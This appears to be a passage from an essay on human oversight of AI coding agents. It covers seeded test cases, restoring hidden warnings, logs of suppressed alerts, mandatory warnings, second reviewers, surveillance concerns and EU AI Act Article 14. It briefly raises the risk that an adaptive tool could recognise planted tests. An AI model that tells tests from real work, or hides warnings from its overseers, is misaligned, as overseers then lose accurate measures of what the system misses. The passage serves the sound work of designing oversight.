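Pooling the 600 results for each kind of problem reduces the margin of error to about 4 points, which is enough to notice that the team has become much worse at packages but not to find out who needs help. A company could instead test each supervisor only on the kind of problem for which the tool has changed their screen most. That would take 600 cases rather than 3,000, but it would miss weaknesses unrelated to the tool.

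Airports have had the same problem with sample sizes. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, compared each cabin-baggage screener's results on even days with their results on odd days. After seven months, the correlation was only 0.33. For screeners of checked baggage, who saw harder images, it was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. Most of the cabin screeners caught nearly all the fictional threats, so their scores differed little. Hard test cases are therefore more useful than easy ones.

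Where the cases enter the system matters as much as how many there are. Fictional threats appear on the image the screener has to examine. In an adaptive tool, the company should insert each case before the software decides what to display. If it inserts them afterwards, Ruth will see every test package with its warning, and the company will measure her response to warnings she no longer gets in real work. The tool must also be unable to recognise a test, and the planted command must be blocked from running if Ruth approves it.

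### Bringing back hidden warnings

A company can bring back a random share of the suppressed alerts to find out what the tool is hiding in real work, which seeded cases can't show. This also eases the selective labels problem.

Suppose a tool hides 1,000 alerts a month across a team of 20. It picks 50 at random and restores them to the supervisors' screens, and a security specialist independently checks the same 50. If two of them concern real problems, the best estimate is that 40 of the 1,000 do. The true number could be from about 5 to 140, but even five may be unacceptable if each is a malicious package.

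The specialist's judgement is essential because Ruth would dismiss the restored package warnings as she did the original ones. If the company looked only at supervisors' reactions, the tool would count her dismissals as proof that hiding the warnings was correct.

Each supervisor gets only two or three extra alerts a month, so they add little fatigue. The 50 alerts cost $750 at the $15 per alert assumed in the earlier examples, plus the specialist's time. Trust may be a bigger problem. A supervisor who has dismissed a warning twenty times may think the tool is broken when the warning reappears, so the company should explain in advance that dismissed warnings will return.

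A log of suppressed alerts takes less work and covers all of them. For each alert, the log should record what it was about, who would have seen it, when, and which rule or prediction suppressed it. If a later scan finds a malicious package, investigators can then check whether the tool had flagged it and whether Ruth ever saw the flag.

The log is also useful before anything goes wrong. If Dan saw 55 of his last 60 package warnings and Ruth saw two of hers, a manager can ask why. Someone other than Ruth has to read it, though. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from "systemic" oversight, in which people study the results of many cases over days or weeks and then change the system. Reading these logs is part of systemic oversight. The log's main weakness is that it contains only problems the software detected, so it can't replace seeded cases.

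### Warnings that no personal setting can remove

Some warnings are important enough that every supervisor should get them. A shared minimum is a list of these warnings, which neither the tool's predictions nor a supervisor's own settings can switch off. It prevents the tool from hiding a critical warning because a supervisor has repeatedly dismissed it. Claude Code's auto mode applies a similar principle when it sets aside users' broad permission rules.

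Hospitals have had to decide what belongs on such a list. *On the alert* (Coleman, van der Sijs and colleagues, 2013) reports the conclusions of a European workshop on prescription warnings. The participants thought that letting individual prescribers turn warnings off might have some benefit but could also lead to errors, particularly when a prescriber was busy or distracted. They discussed three grades of warning: never prescribe this, prescribe it only under certain conditions, and prescribe it if the benefit outweighs the harm. The first grade is the natural candidate for a shared minimum. The paper also describes studies in which groups of clinicians agreed on which alerts a hospital could safely turn off, so that the decision didn't rest with one doctor.

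Adapting an interface to the setting is safer than adapting it to the person using it. Coleman and colleagues give the example of a warning that two drugs together may cause excessive sedation. A general practitioner needs this warning, but it makes little sense in an operating theatre, where the patient is under anaesthetic. A hospital can suppress it there without considering who usually ignores it.

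The burden depends on how long the list is. Two unavoidable package warnings a day would hardly bother Ruth, but she would probably approve 60 without reading them. A shared minimum guarantees only that the warning appears, so the company still has to test whether people act on it.

### A second reviewer with a different screen

A second person can catch what the first one missed, including problems that neither the tool nor the seeded cases covered. That person should use the standard display, or at least one adapted differently, and should judge the case before seeing the first decision. Otherwise, the two may share a blind spot.

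Becker and colleagues note that experiments disagree on whether a second searcher reduces misses of rare targets, and that reviewing everything twice may be too expensive. A company could review a random sample instead, but this finds rare problems slowly. Suppose Ruth approves 100 flagged packages a month, two of them malicious. If Dan rechecks a random tenth and catches every malicious one in that sample, he will find one about every five months. He would find them sooner if the company sent him the packages whose warnings the tool had hidden from Ruth.

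Second review can also damage trust if people see it only as a search for their mistakes. Having Ruth and Dan review each other's work may help, since Ruth would find some of the deletions that Dan missed.

### What supervisors need from these checks

All these checks add work to a job that people may already find dull. The three-month study of university tutors by Faas and colleagues gives the best available picture of such a job. The eight tutors had to review at least five conversations a week and comment on how the AI learning assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

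The workload was manageable and the tutors had plenty of freedom, but one said the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Besides the repetition, the tutors complained that they had little contact with students and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything.

After two months, the researchers changed the interface. Besides the filter for choosing conversations, they added a page for sharing interesting cases with other tutors, an inbox with feedback on the tutors' comments, a way to save cases for later and a way to message students. They also revised the assistant's instructions once, based on the comments so far. The tutors most valued the filter and the sharing page. Seven of the eight gave higher ratings for mastery (feeling competent and knowing what they were doing) after the changes, but they still doubted that their comments mattered.

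Another of their problems was that nobody had decided exactly how the assistant should behave, and an interface couldn't solve that. One tutor noticed that they had objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that the organisation has to set the standard. The same applies to seeded cases, since a company can't score Ruth on packages until it has decided which ones she should block.

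The study had only eight tutors, who used the new features for about three weeks, and it didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. But it suggests that supervisors would accept these checks more readily if they could see the results. If a restored warning leads to a fix in the tool, the company should tell the person who received the warning.

### Is this workplace surveillance?

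Seeded cases, logs and second reviews together give an employer a detailed record of each supervisor's mistakes. Supervisors have good reason to worry about how the employer will use it. Buser and colleagues report that some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their projection scores, and that screeners who score too low often have to retrain and recertify before returning to work.

One reply is that a tool that adapts to individuals already records what each one does. Seeded cases at least add evidence of whether those actions were right, and could protect Ruth if her manager blamed her for a warning she never saw. This is a fair point against a company that wants tailoring without testing, but it won't persuade a supervisor who also objects to the tailoring. It is better to offer that supervisor the standard screen.

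Measurement also doesn't have to lead to punishment. The company could use individual scores only to choose help and training, delete them after a few months, and give managers, including those who decide pay, only team averages. Supervisors can know that tests take place without knowing which cases are tests, as screeners do.

Statistical reliability is another reason to keep the scores out of pay decisions. Buser and colleagues say that a score with consequences for an individual should have a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. Above 0.9, over 90% of the variation between people's scores reflects real differences rather than chance. In the last half-year of their data, a screener would have needed 728 projected images to reach 0.9, and none had that many. Penalties would also encourage people to learn what a planted case looks like, or to block anything doubtful. Hofer and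 Schwaninger found that some cabin screeners never raised an alarm on a bag without a fictional threat, while one raised an alarm on 19% of such bags, so a high detection score can partly reflect a habit of raising alarms.

Supervisors have a privacy interest, and so do the people whose data they review. The tutors had to read what students had written, and Faas and colleagues warn that more contact with students also makes individual students more visible to tutors. A second reviewer or a detailed log likewise exposes customers' data to more people.

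### What does EU law require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produces
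- intervene, or stop it safely

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 generally also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The article doesn't mention tailoring an interface to an individual supervisor, but a tool that hid warnings from someone because they tended to ignore them would be hard to reconcile with the duty to let that person monitor the system. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. Ruth could pass a course on the subject and go on approving packages as before, and the article doesn't require anyone to measure how many problems she misses.

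Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed it. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will start to apply in 2028.

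An ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk. According to National Law Review's account of the amendment, Annex III covers areas such as credit, education, law enforcement and employment. The employment category includes AI systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A tool that scored Ruth's work and adapted her screen to the scores might fall under Article 14 even if the agent she supervises does not.
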